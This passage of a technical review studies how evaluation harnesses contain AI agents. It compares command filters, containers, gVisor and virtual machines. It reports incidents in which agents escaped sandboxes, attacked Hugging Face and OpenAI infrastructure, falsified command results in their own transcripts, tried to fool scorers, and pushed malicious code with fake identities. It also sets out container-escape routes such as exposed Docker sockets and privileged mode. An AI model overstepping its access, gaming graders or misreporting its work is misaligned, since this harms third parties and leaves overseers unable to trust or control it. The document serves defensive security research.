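Agents also persist when blocked, even without an attacker or any bad intent. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 under limits that the operating system enforced. The strictest setting removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and allowed connections only to a fixed list of sites. On the tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Agents that hit the network limit did so an average of 10.5 times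 per run.

The researchers, who work for Accomplish AI, also read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks. They attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source code when the usual method was blocked. These were legitimate ways to finish the task, but an agent with this habit is likely to look for a way around a denylist too, and the list will often leave one open.

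Agents sometimes remove restrictions that block them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), one agent found that a file was read-only, changed the permission and edited the file, although it had been given a policy on protected files. Filters can also fail to enforce the rules they already have. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public reports about coding agents, includes a case in which Gemini CLI showed fourteen deny rules as active while the agent twice deleted a branch. The study classes this as a broken control rather than a missing rule.

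The attacks in HarnessSecurity-Bench were fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, using attacks that adapted to each defence. One defence, Circuit Breakers, failed against 100% of them on a standard test. The paper concludes that nobody should call a defence robust after testing it only on a fixed set of attacks. The 1.3% in HarnessSecurity-Bench is therefore a fair estimate for the attacks it tested, but probably much too low for an agent that keeps looking for a way past the filter.

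Isolation hasn't been put through an equivalent of ShellSieve's test either. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on isolation had retested its own defence against that kind of search. Researchers have tested containers in other ways, but not by running the same search against both filters and isolation.

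### From coding agents to evaluation harnesses

None of the three groups tested filters in an evaluation harness. The technical findings should still carry over well to harnesses that let a model issue shell commands, because the shell and many of the programs are the same. Two of ShellSieve's operations could also be used to cheat on a test, since printing a file could reveal the answers and writing to one could change the score.

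A harness that uses a container with fewer programs than ShellSieve's Debian machine would leave fewer bypasses. But a programming test normally has to let the model write a program and run it. That program can read or write files itself, so the model doesn't need the commands missing from the list. For these tests, a command filter is probably weaker than ShellSieve's figures suggest. The figures are of little use for judging harnesses that pass Python code to exec(), since no shell is involved.

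Most evaluations also run with nobody available to approve commands. The harness has to run or refuse doubtful commands that a coding agent would send to its user, so it can't get the protection that Continue has with its normal settings. When agents skipped approval in tests by Zhu and colleagues, attack success rose from 29.2% to 95.6% and utility from 77.1% to 95.4%. The reviewer in their comparison was another model, so the figures might differ with a human reviewer.

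The attack success rates are harder to apply to evaluation harnesses. All three groups assumed an outsider who influences the agent's actions, usually by planting instructions. In an evaluation, the more likely threat is a model seeking a higher score, and none of these studies measured how often such a model gets past a command filter. BenchJack's attack on NetArena's command denylists showed that a bypass existed, but its agent was told to find one.

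An evaluator can avoid most of the drawbacks of network isolation by choosing tasks that work offline. Stricter limits can change what a benchmark measures, though. Under the strictest setting that Davidovich and colleagues tested, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. Some correct work also failed because of the scoring. In one task, the agents could no longer install a tool in the usual place, so they put it in their own workspace, which the original check didn't cover. Correcting the check raised the success rate on that task from 0% to 80.6%.

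## Tests of containers and their settings

A harness can run model-written code in a container instead of filtering it, but how well this protects the machine depends on the container's settings. Few researchers have tested this. Rashidi places only six of the 39 papers in his review under "escape and adversarial benchmarks". One of them, SandboxEval by Rabin and colleagues, tests what ordinary harmful code can do in a given environment. Another, SandboxEscapeBench from AISI and the University of Oxford, puts a model in a container with a known weakness and tells it to escape.

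### What SandboxEval checks

SandboxEval has 51 tests, each a short Python program that imitates something harmful. Rabin and colleagues wrote the tests by hand for the stage when a harness scores a model's answers. The tests should work in any Linux environment.

| Group | Checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing information | 19 | Reading environment variables, listing the system's users, listing every file on the system |
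| Changing files | 17 | Deleting a file, altering its contents, opening it to every user |
| Contacting the outside | 8 | Requesting a web page, sending an email, uploading to cloud storage |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Filling the disk, gaining root access, shutting the machine down |

Carrying out all of these acts could have wrecked the machine, so Rabin and colleagues fully ran only the checks that expose information. To test whether code could change files, they looked at the user's access rights and inferred that the code could alter any file the user was allowed to write to. They used harmless proxies for outside contact and dangerous operations. For example, they took the ability to write random bytes to arbitrary folders as a sign that code might be able to fill the disk. They acknowledge that a proxy indicates a risk without proving that the harmful act would succeed.

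Each check returns "accessed", "denied" or "unknown". A check counts as "denied" if it doesn't produce the expected result, which can happen for reasons unrelated to security. For example, the check that reads temperature and battery sensors was denied on the tested platform, but a rented cloud machine may have no such sensors.

### Results on Dyff and on a laptop

The platform was Dyff, which Rabin and colleagues' own institute develops as an open-source system for evaluating AI models. Users can upload their own analysis code, so Dyff's developers have to treat all of it as hostile.

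Dyff runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Each piece of untrusted code runs in its own container without root privileges. The container uses gVisor, which handles most of a program's system calls so that they don't go straight to the host's kernel. A network rule blocks all traffic except to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs. Dyff also limits each job's time and resources and gives it a read-only copy of the data it needs.

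These settings did most of what Dyff's developers wanted. All eight checks for outside contact and all seven for dangerous operations were denied. The code couldn't list other users or their processes, and couldn't open root's home folder. It could read details of the processor, memory and disk, but Rabin and colleagues judged that this gave it little help in reaching the host.

A search through ten levels of folders found 5,901 files that the code could write to. All of them were in /tmp, which holds temporary files, or /proc, which mainly holds information about the user's own processes, so the number of writable files is a poor guide to the danger.

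Worryingly, the code could read environment variables containing keys, network addresses and hashes. This finding led Dyff's developers to review which variables the container needed. Rabin and colleagues don't say what the keys gave access to or whether an attacker could have used them. The closed network would have stopped code from sending a key directly to an outsider, though perhaps not from printing it in the results.

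On a research laptop, every network check and the checks for a forced restart or shutdown succeeded. This supports Rabin and colleagues' concern about people running model-written code directly on their own machines. The comparison doesn't show how much each of Dyff's settings contributed, because the laptop had none of them. Dyff's network rule clearly explains the blocked connections, and Rabin and colleagues attribute several of the other blocked actions to the lack of root privileges.

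They also cite a survey by the security company Sysdig, in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. This suggests that Dyff is more tightly configured than most. "Elevated" could mean much less than Docker's privileged setting, though, so the survey doesn't show that 76% of containers used that setting.

SandboxEval is useful for catching configuration mistakes, but it does not imitate an attacker well. Each program tries one thing and stops, while an attacker could use the result of one attempt to plan the next. None of the 51 checks looks for test answers or tries to change a score, and none looks specifically for Docker's control socket.

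### Why some settings give access to the host

The kernel isolates a container by refusing certain requests from the programs inside it. A privileged container gives up most of those refusals.

Giving a container access to the host's devices is enough to expose the host's files. A container has its own file system, so its programs normally can't see those files. But the files are stored on a disk, which is a device, and a program that can use the disk directly can reach them without going through the container's file system. The program can also change kernel settings, which affect the whole machine because the container and the host share one kernel. Installing the latest updates won't help, because the operator's settings allow this access and no software bug is needed.

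Exposing the Docker control socket to code inside a container effectively gives that code root access to the host. Even if the container is tightly restricted, the code can have Docker start a second container with fewer restrictions. The Docker service cannot distinguish commands sent by the operator's script from those sent by model-written code.

A shared folder can cause the same problem if it contains the host's configuration files and the container can write to them. The host later reads those files and acts on them with its own permissions.

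The US cybersecurity agency CISA included a section on restricting privileged containers in its *Security Guidance for 5G Cloud Infrastructures Part II* (2021). The BenchJack audit found that the evaluation harnesses of AgentBench and NetArena still use such containers.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can exploit such mistakes. It uses 18 tasks, each with a known weakness planted in it. Four tasks concern Kubernetes and similar software for managing groups of containers, eight concern the settings of a single container or the software that runs it, and six concern the kernel.

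The researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, because a successful escape from an ordinary container would put their own machine at risk. They put a secret string in a file on the virtual machine. A model that escaped the container could read the file but was still confined to the virtual machine. To pass, the model had to submit the exact string.

This strict test was necessary because some models reported escapes that hadn't happened. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 86.7% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong strings per run.

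The model could run any command in the container, usually as root, and had an internet connection but no search tool. According to the prompt, the model was helping ethical security researchers and could do anything necessary to complete the challenge. It was told to escape but not which weakness was present. Nine models each attempted every task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

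One security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional familiar with container escapes would need. Two more experts rated them independently. Any two of the three gave identical ratings to only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, but they never differed by more than two levels. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the nine models, were:

| Level | Tasks | Type of weakness | Estimated time for a professional | Result |
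|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Privileged container, exposed Docker controls, writable folder of host settings | Under 10 minutes | Reliable escape |
| 2 | 3 | An excessive kernel power, access to the host's processes, excessive rights over a group of containers | 10 to 30 minutes | Reliable escape |
| 3 | 7 | Other excessive kernel powers, known flaws in the kernel or container software | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% of attempts |
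| 4 | 2 | Known flaws in Kubernetes software | 30 minutes to 1 hour | No escapes |
| 5 | 3 | Harder known flaws in the kernel or container software | 1 to 2 hours | No escapes |

Marchand and colleagues describe success on the two easiest levels as high without giving an exact rate, but their other figures allow an estimate for Opus 4.5. It succeeded in 49% of its 90 attempts, or about 44. At level 3 it succeeded in 40% of 35 attempts, or 14, and it never succeeded at levels 4 and 5. That leaves

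44 − 14 = 30

successes at levels 1 and 2, where it made 30 attempts. It therefore seems to have escaped every time, or very nearly, when the fault was a simple one.

The 40% figure at level 3 is less precise because it comes from so few attempts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 56%, and it averages results across seven quite different weaknesses.

### Willingness, budget and public settings

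A model may score low on SandboxEscapeBench because it is reluctant to attack, even if it could escape the container. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but escaped in only 27% of attempts, against 50% for GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped trying before its tokens ran out in 92.3% of its failures, whereas Opus 4.5 never gave up early. About 46% of GPT-5.2's runs contained language resembling a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. Reluctance may therefore explain at least part of the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.

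A model's reluctance is a poor way to protect the host from accidents, because a model can refuse only what it recognises as dangerous. RedCode, another benchmark in Rashidi's review, tested 19 models on more than 4,000 risky cases. Agents were more likely to reject risky actions on the operating system than code with subtle bugs.

The success rate across all tasks also rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in the number of tokens the model could produce added about the same number of percentage points. A model that fails to escape a container in a short test may well escape it in a longer one. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so a persistent attacker could afford to repeat them.

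Marchand and colleagues also ran a version in which they told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5 when it had plenty of tokens, so for some models, finding the weakness is a large part of the work. A benchmark developer who publishes the harness's container settings may be revealing such a weakness, although publication also lets outsiders report the mistake.

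During development, models found four escape routes that Marchand and colleagues had not intended. Two relied on default login details left active on the virtual machine, and the other two used a kernel flaw different from the planted one. The researchers closed these routes and checked later escapes for more. These accidental openings are better evidence about real configurations than the planted faults are, because security specialists had built the environment and believed it had no such openings.

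### Claude Mythos Preview and the crashed sandboxes

Within two months of the first results, Marchand and colleagues tested a new group of models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts and solved every task at least once, including all five at levels 4 and 5.

In all 14 of its failures, the sandbox had crashed and left the model unable to run further commands. Other models also broke their sandboxes:

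| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

The models caused these crashes while trying destructive attacks, usually early in the attempt. Marchand and colleagues count them as failures because a crash in a real system would attract attention and end the agent's run. That makes sense if the goal is to steal something unnoticed, but for the operator of a harness, the crash itself is damage. In 18 of the 75 crashes they identified, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. If the container had run directly on the harness's own machine, a similar crash could have brought down the harness and every other evaluation on it.

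Mythos Preview's 84% success rate probably understates its ability, because it might have completed some of the 14 failed attempts in an environment that recovered from crashes.

Marchand and colleagues compare its 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, a model less than five months older. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved at least once, since Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of attempts. The larger token budget probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the rise was still fast compared with Cybench, the set of security puzzles that NIST also examined, where the best scores took about 18 months to go from roughly 10% to 82%.

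The published results end with these models, and stronger ones have appeared since. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 improved modestly on cybersecurity benchmarks, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 on its own tests. Newer models would therefore probably escape these containers at least as often if they tried. SandboxEscapeBench can no longer measure much of the difference, because Mythos Preview has already solved every public task. AISI keeps private tasks for its own evaluations.

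GPT-5.5 failed more than twice as often as Mythos Preview on this benchmark, though Epoch AI also mentions sceptics who point out that the two models match on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

### Planted faults and well-configured containers

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench had a weakness that the researchers knew how to exploit, so Mythos Preview's result doesn't mean that it can escape every container. The catalogued software flaws among these weaknesses date from 2016 to 2024, and installing the available updates would have removed them. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the original results, states that every successful breakout used an already public vulnerability.

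Nobody has reported a comparable test of a patched, well-configured container. Dyff is close to such an environment, but Rabin and colleagues tested it only with fixed programs. Marchand and colleagues used capable attackers, but only against containers with known faults. They also usually gave the attacker root access inside the container, which Dyff doesn't allow.

A fully patched container may not be safe from the best models either. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview can find previously unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into complete attacks. The study measured attacks on software in general, so it doesn't show how often a model could find a new way out of a container.

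Models in SandboxEscapeBench are also told to escape, whereas a model in an ordinary evaluation has a different task and might never examine its container. The success rates, like BenchJack's, therefore measure what a model can do when it tries. But a model may have a reason to look outside its container if that could raise its score, and OpenAI's o1 did look outside through an exposed Docker interface during a 2024 security exercise.

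The benchmark also had no defenders monitoring the container or trying to stop the attack, so the model didn't have to hide what it was doing. Marchand and colleagues warn that their results don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed against a defended system. This limitation matters less for the many evaluation harnesses that run thousands of programs with nobody watching.

Comparing these success rates directly with the results for command filters would also be wrong, because Chen and Lin tested denylists as written, whereas Marchand and colleagues put the holes in their containers on purpose. Comparing the repairs is more useful. An operator can fix most of the easy faults in SandboxEscapeBench by removing a setting, and many of the others by installing an update. Completing a denylist is far more work, as ShellSieve's results showed.

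### A virtual machine around the container

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises operators to prepare for a container to fail. According to Marchand and colleagues, its guidance says that the isolation the kernel provides to a standard container is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. The NCSC recommends, as a bare minimum, isolation by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. The container should run inside a virtual machine, with any unneeded network access and other privileges removed.

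MITRE explains that containers generally provide weaker isolation than a hypervisor because an operating system's kernel typically has a larger attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker might find a flaw. It also notes that containers have less performance overhead and that designers can use both together.

SandboxEscapeBench runs its container inside a virtual machine, which was useful during development. When models logged in to the virtual machine with the default login details, they had escaped the container but were still separated from the machine running the evaluation. The benchmark doesn't measure how hard it is to escape a virtual machine, because Marchand and colleagues excluded attacks on the hypervisor. The case for hypervisors therefore rests on their smaller attack surface, which these experiments don't test.

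The NCSC published further advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which models acted without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommends separating an agent's execution from the supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible.

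Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox and operators should use several layers of isolation. The options for separating an agent from other work range from running it alongside other programs with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. The four levels of network access range from an unrestricted connection to no outside access, with the model hosted locally. For particularly risky work, the NCSC considers the most robust choice to be a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance.

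The NCSC's advice also covers the kind of leak that SandboxEval found on Dyff. The NCSC treats every key an agent can use as adding to the damage the agent could do. It suggests using keys that expire quickly, or a proxy (a separate program that adds the key to outgoing requests so that the agent never sees it).

The NCSC also tells operators to check their configurations regularly. A harness developer could run SandboxEval after every settings change and add checks for privileged mode and the Docker control socket.

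## Incidents in which tested models reached beyond the test

The models in SandboxEscapeBench broke out of containers because researchers told them to. Other models have gone beyond their test environments without being told to, while trying to complete a task. Most were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof.

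### An open Docker interface in 2024

The o1 system card, OpenAI's 2024 report on the model's safety tests, describes an early case. A preview version of o1 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise whose target was meant to run in a separate container. A fault in the evaluation software kept that container from starting, so the model couldn't solve the task as intended. It searched the network and found the evaluation host's Docker interface, which a configuration mistake had left open. The model used the interface to investigate the fault and, when it couldn't repair the target, started a new copy in a way that revealed the flag.

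OpenAI reported no damage and regarded the behaviour as ordinary troubleshooting. The model seems to have used its access only to finish the task, but with Docker's controls exposed, the container no longer protected the host.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous security work. The agents worked in separate containers with no direct internet connection, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's research network that fetched packages from outside.

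According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent took control of the virtual machine running its container on 9 July and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a permitted service that could make outside connections.

Artifactory also let the agents communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep the tens of thousands it launched isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents could leave messages in Artifactory's storage using only the permission they needed to install packages. About 1,200 agents used this storage as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

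The agents found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the public internet and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its live service, gained administrator access to a group of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and some internal data, and misused accounts or programs belonging to customers of two other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

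Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

Warning signs appeared before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May, during training. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI removed the agents' shared password, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Within two days an agent had found another way through. The repair had closed particular routes, but the agents could still reach a complicated service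 with outside access. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI and METR give different motives for the attack, though in both accounts the agents were seeking a passing score. OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's account has more detailed support, because its investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

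The agents probably didn't need Hugging Face to get a flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags. They didn't simply submit the flags because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each one. METR believes OpenAI had never implemented that check.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

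Some agents also altered the record of their own actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had falsified the result of a command. All the examples it noticed were small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received. Evaluators who plan to catch cheating by reading transcripts need to make sure the agent can't change them.

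METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in its analysis. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise. The investigators couldn't question the research model that led the attack. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its own findings.

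### OpenAI's own computers on 19 July

Six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents broke into more of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In one run, they used a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container running Artifactory. They then took control of the host machine and moved on to others. SandboxEscapeBench had tested models on the same general type of weakness.

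In a separate run, agents using a different unreleased model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They used the keys to regain administrator access about two weeks after OpenAI repaired the service. They then took control of a group of cloud machines and may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. OpenAI also says, in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

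That last detail connects the break-in to the score tampering that BenchJack found inside benchmarks. An agent could raise its score by attacking the computers around the test if the grading code is there.

OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity the same day, which led to the discovery of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. METR's investigation didn't cover these events, so the evidence for them comes from OpenAI.

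### Internet access at AISI

No agent escaped in AISI's incident later that month. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for security exercises) and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and ran the models without their developers' filters against dangerous security work. OpenAI (2026) notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet.

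In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. After someone challenged the submission in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to persuade other people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, and it left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

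The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation found no real-world harm. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented a worse result.

The sandbox protected AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But AISI had opened the network for downloads, and the same connection let the agents publish code and contact strangers. Limiting the agents to approved sites would have helped, but probably not enough on its own. GitHub, where Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, is also a common source of security tools, so AISI would have needed to restrict what the agents could do there.

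AISI and Anthropic both published further investigations in October. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An operator therefore can't count on a model to stop when its target is real, even if the model can tell that it is.

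AISI (2026) similarly concluded that evaluation environments have to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in AISI's security tests at the time but no longer is.

### Misconfigured tests at Irregular

Claude models had also broken into real systems during tests, but not by leaving ExploitGym. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests were capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a company that evaluates models' security skills. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected, so it could get online without escaping the test environment.

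Three models compromised three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. The model had considered that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

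Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts that Anthropic's first review had missed. The same partner had built all four exercises, so Anthropic's reviews are not evidence that a second laboratory's agents left the benchmark from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In a misconfigured Irregular test, an OpenAI model also broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

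Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's NCSC, distinguishes these cases in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI's agents found a way out, tests by Anthropic and Meta were connected by accident, and AISI connected its agents on purpose. Martin sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure. Anthropic discovered the break-ins in the Irregular tests only by reviewing old transcripts, which supports his view. But OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack and the run continued, so a lack of monitoring explains that case less well.

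### How often this happens

The published counts look very different from one another:

| Tests | Runs or agents | Number that went beyond the test |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym at OpenAI | Tens of thousands of agents | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 of them in the attack |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 runs | 9 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 runs | 1 |
| AISI, the five other models | 44 runs | 0 |
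| Anthropic's first review of Claude | 141,006 runs | 6 |

The table's 21% rate for Claude going beyond the test at AISI isn't comparable with the near-zero rates elsewhere, because every agent at AISI had an open connection, whereas Anthropic counted all runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained one. The runs at AISI also influenced each other, because agents reused what earlier agents had left behind, so the nine Mythos 5 runs aren't independent. The message board had a similar effect at OpenAI. Nobody knows how many comparable tests developers and evaluators have run, or how many incidents they have missed.

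The missing safeguards also make it hard to apply these figures to released products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with the software and instructions of Codex, its coding product, could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the ExploitGym task to less than 1% of its original level. An evaluation harness may well lack those protections, particularly if it is meant to measure how dangerous a model can be.

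These tests show that models trying to score well will use real openings, including services the operator meant them to use. The tests don't measure how often a model would get past a keyword filter, because none of them relied on one to contain the model.

This also happens outside security exercises, in tasks that don't call for breaking into anything. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. After a long search for another solution, the agent tried to break through Artifactory to reach the files. It failed, but by the end of the month other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory.

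## What has to replace the filters

A filter is meant to predict from a program's text what the program will do. The alternative is to run the program where it can do little harm, whatever its text contains. This takes several layers, because no single mechanism protects against all of damage to the host, theft of secrets and false scores. It makes sense to start with the protections that are easiest to add, since the stronger ones don't replace them. For example, a program in its own virtual machine still needs a time limit.

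### A separate process and a separate user

The simplest step is to start a child process with no environment variables and cap its use of the machine before the model's code begins. A small web service described in healeycodes' *Running Untrusted Python Code* takes roughly this approach. Each submitted program gets a new Python process, which limits its own processor time, memory and the size of the files it writes. The process can't lift those limits later, so they still apply when the untrusted code runs. The service also kills the process from outside after two seconds, which stops programs that merely wait and use almost no processor time.

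This stops endless loops and runaway memory use, and it keeps any API keys in the harness's environment from being passed to the program. But the file size limit applies to each file separately, so a program could fill the disk with many small files. The program can also use the network and open or delete any file that the user's account can.

The operator can limit the code's file access by running it under a separate user account with few rights. The account might own one temporary folder, have read-only access to Python and its libraries, and have no access to keys or answers, since a program can copy any file it can read. The operating system then blocks any attempt to delete the harness's files, however the code is written. Samples that run at the same time need different accounts, because processes under one account can usually interfere with each other.

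An unprivileged account protects well against accidents but less well against a capable attacker, who may find a flaw that gives root access. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for its evaluation framework Inspect, warns users not to rely on a non-root account to contain an adversarial model.

### A filter on system calls

A program can calculate in its own memory, but it must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Linux's seccomp feature lets a process give the kernel a list of the system calls it may make from then on. The process can't withdraw the list, and the kernel checks every later call against it.

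Seccomp is also a filter, but it checks the system calls a program makes. A program can spell or compute the name of the function that opens files in many ways, but the request still ends in one of a few system calls. The kernel checks each call as it happens, so seccomp comes much closer than a text filter to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

In its strictest mode, seccomp lets a process do little more than exit and use files that are already open. healeycodes wrote a custom list of allowed system calls that permits writing to the program's two output streams, and set the kernel to return a permission error for blocked calls. The process applies the list only after Python has started, because the interpreter needs many other calls to load.

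A list this short suits a function that returns a number. It can still make correct answers fail, because importing a module Python hasn't loaded usually requires opening the module's file, which the list blocks. An agent needs far more calls, since it edits files and runs compilers. Seccomp can't filter by file path, so once the operator permits opening files, the account's permissions have to protect individual files. Each permitted call still runs in the host's kernel, and a flaw there could let the program take control.

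### A container without extra privileges

A container combines these protections with a file system of its own. The operator mainly has to avoid undoing them by running the container in privileged mode or giving it access to the Docker control socket, host devices or writable host folders. Operators can also restrict a container more than Docker does by default. Wang and colleagues report that BenchJack audits benchmarks in a container that starts with all of the kernel's administrator powers removed.

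By default, Inspect will not start a Docker sandbox that can write to a folder on the host. UK AISI explains that an agent could use such a folder to rewrite the configuration file that sets the privileges of later samples. The check covers only shared folders, so a developer can still expose the host by adding Docker's control socket or turning on privileged mode. The operator is also responsible for installing security updates for Docker and the host.

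The container's limits can be very strict for short Python problems. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, gives an example for HumanEval with no network, 256 megabytes of memory, one processor and a 30-second limit. If the container holds no secrets, the code has little to steal and no direct way to send it anywhere.

The shared kernel is the main remaining danger to the host. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. They note that the largest providers typically use stronger isolation, while many open-source agents use ordinary Docker because it is fast and compatible with existing software.

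### gVisor and the Codex sandbox

gVisor places another program between the container and the host's kernel. This program runs as an ordinary process and answers most system calls itself, with its own code for handling files, memory and processes. It makes some calls to the host's kernel, but far fewer kinds than a normal container can make. If Linux has a flaw in an unusual system call, code in the container may be unable to reach it, because gVisor handles that call. An attacker would then need a flaw in gVisor itself or in one of the calls that gVisor still makes. The drawback is that gVisor doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux, so some programs run slowly or fail.

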